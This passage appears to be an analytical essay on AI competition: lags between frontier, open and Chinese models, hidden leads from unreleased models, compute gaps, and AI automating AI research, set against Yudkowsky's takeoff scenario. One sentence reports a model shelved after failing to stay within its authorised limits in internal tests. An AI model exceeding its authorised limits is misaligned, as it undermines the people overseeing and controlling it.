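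All these figures measure how long ago the leaders were where the follower is now, not how long the follower will take to reach the leaders. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) makes this distinction. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and Z.ai could need much longer than 3.4 months to reach that.

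The lag also depends on whether the leader has just made a large advance. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one company jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. Open developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1's preview, although *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* says R1 didn't completely catch up.

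This is what someone who believes in lumpy progress would expect, but the leads are short. If ability doubles every 120 days, a project with a four-month lead has about twice the ability of its rivals, and one with an eight-month lead has about four times. Those are large commercial advantages, but far smaller than Yudkowsky's local scenario requires.

### What outsiders can't see

Companies have several reasons to keep their best models back, where the indexes can't measure them.

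Some models go only to approved customers, and others go to partners first. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to security organisations it has vetted. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions on hacking and biology, only to organisations it has verified. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners two weeks before everyone else.

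Companies also keep some models entirely to themselves. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public seven weeks after that report, so it probably had a better model than its customers did for at least that long. A typical model leads the index for the same length of time.

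Secrecy about methods has grown as well. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it would not disclose the model's size, training text or training method, partly because of competition. Outsiders also can't distil a model that stays inside the company. Even for public models, OpenAI says it has strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

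Every leading company has unreleased models, so a company's private lead over its rivals isn't necessarily longer than its public one. Suppose two companies release equally good models on the same day. If one finished its model five months ago and the other two months ago, the first had a hidden lead of three months. If both finished five months ago, neither had a hidden lead over the other, even though the public was five months behind both.

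The public record makes it unlikely that any company had a secret lead of several years, since that company would have had to release much weaker models than it could and let competitors take the business. A secret lead of a few months is quite plausible. Whether such a lead is dangerous depends on how fast the technology is improving at the time.

### Ten times the chips

An advantage in computing power is harder to copy than a better design, because a rival can read about the design in a paper but has to buy its own chips.

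Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Chinese companies also face American export controls. Since 2023, every model to lead Epoch AI's index has come from the United States, and Chinese models have been 7 months behind on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Epoch AI made this estimate separately from the one for open-weight models.

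The advantage of having more chips doesn't depend on how many parts intelligence has. A company with ten times the chips can run ten times as many experiments, whether a mind has five parts or 5,000. Yudkowsky made a related point in 2013 about how a well-intentioned project might get ahead. It would most need the best researchers if algorithms matter more than hardware, and computing power if hardware matters more.

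The computing power behind notable models grows 4.1-fold a year, so it takes about 20 months to grow tenfold. A project with a tenth of the leader's chips should therefore be about 20 months behind, a longer lag than anyone has measured. Such followers are more like four to eight months behind, so copying and their own ingenuity must make up much of the difference.

Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold gap by a factor of several. If the factor is four, the remaining 2.5-fold gap would amount to a lead of about eight months. This is only a rough check, because total spending on chips isn't the same as the computing power used in one training run.

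Copying can help richer companies as much as poorer ones, or more. Rich companies read the same papers and can use everything that open developers release, so an idea that makes both kinds of company twice as efficient leaves the gap between them unchanged. Ideas that help more at larger scales, like the Transformer, widen the gap.

### AI that does AI research

Epoch calls the use of AI to do AI research a "wildcard", because the leading companies can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own work. A company's lead would then help it stay ahead, even if rivals had the same number of chips.

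In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude directs the work while people supervise. Anthropic produced these figures itself, using its own models to make the ratings. Even so, it did not credit AI with a sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

A little arithmetic shows why those two statements fit together. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster and everything else takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by:

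1/(1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

If *f* is 0.26 and AI does its share five times faster, the project goes 1.26 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the figure would only be 1.35. To double the pace, it would have to do half the work in no time at all. (The 26 per cent may not correspond to 26 per cent of the time, so this is only a guide.)

OpenAI similarly says that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first publicly released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement. In 2025 it defined this level as equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

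Models look less capable in outside tests. Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own work, which includes designing experiments and writing short research reports. In October, models did best at well-defined jobs such as coding, and worst at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of these newest models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An AI company has more engineering work to hand over than a research institute does, so it may well get more out of the same models.

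Cunningham and others concluded in September 2026 that AI does not yet contribute enough to AI research to make progress self-sustaining. In Yudkowsky's terms, *k* is still below 1, so progress would fade if people stopped contributing.

Feedback can widen a lead without being self-sustaining, though. If *k* is 0.5 at the leading company, every improvement its people make eventually turns into 2. If *k* is 0.3 at a rival with weaker models, every improvement turns into about 1.4. Even if the two teams were equally talented, the leader would pull further ahead each year. Fable 5.2's unusually high score might be an early sign of this, but Bogaart and colleagues rightly say that it is only one data point.

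The leader loses much of this advantage if it sells the model. Anyone, including engineers at OpenAI's competitors, can now rent GPT-6.2 Astra for $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. AI developers usually forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs, but stopping a rival's engineers from using a chatbot to find a bug is much harder. To keep the benefit to itself, OpenAI would have to hold its best research model off the market and give up the revenue, as Yudkowsky's five-second inventor would.
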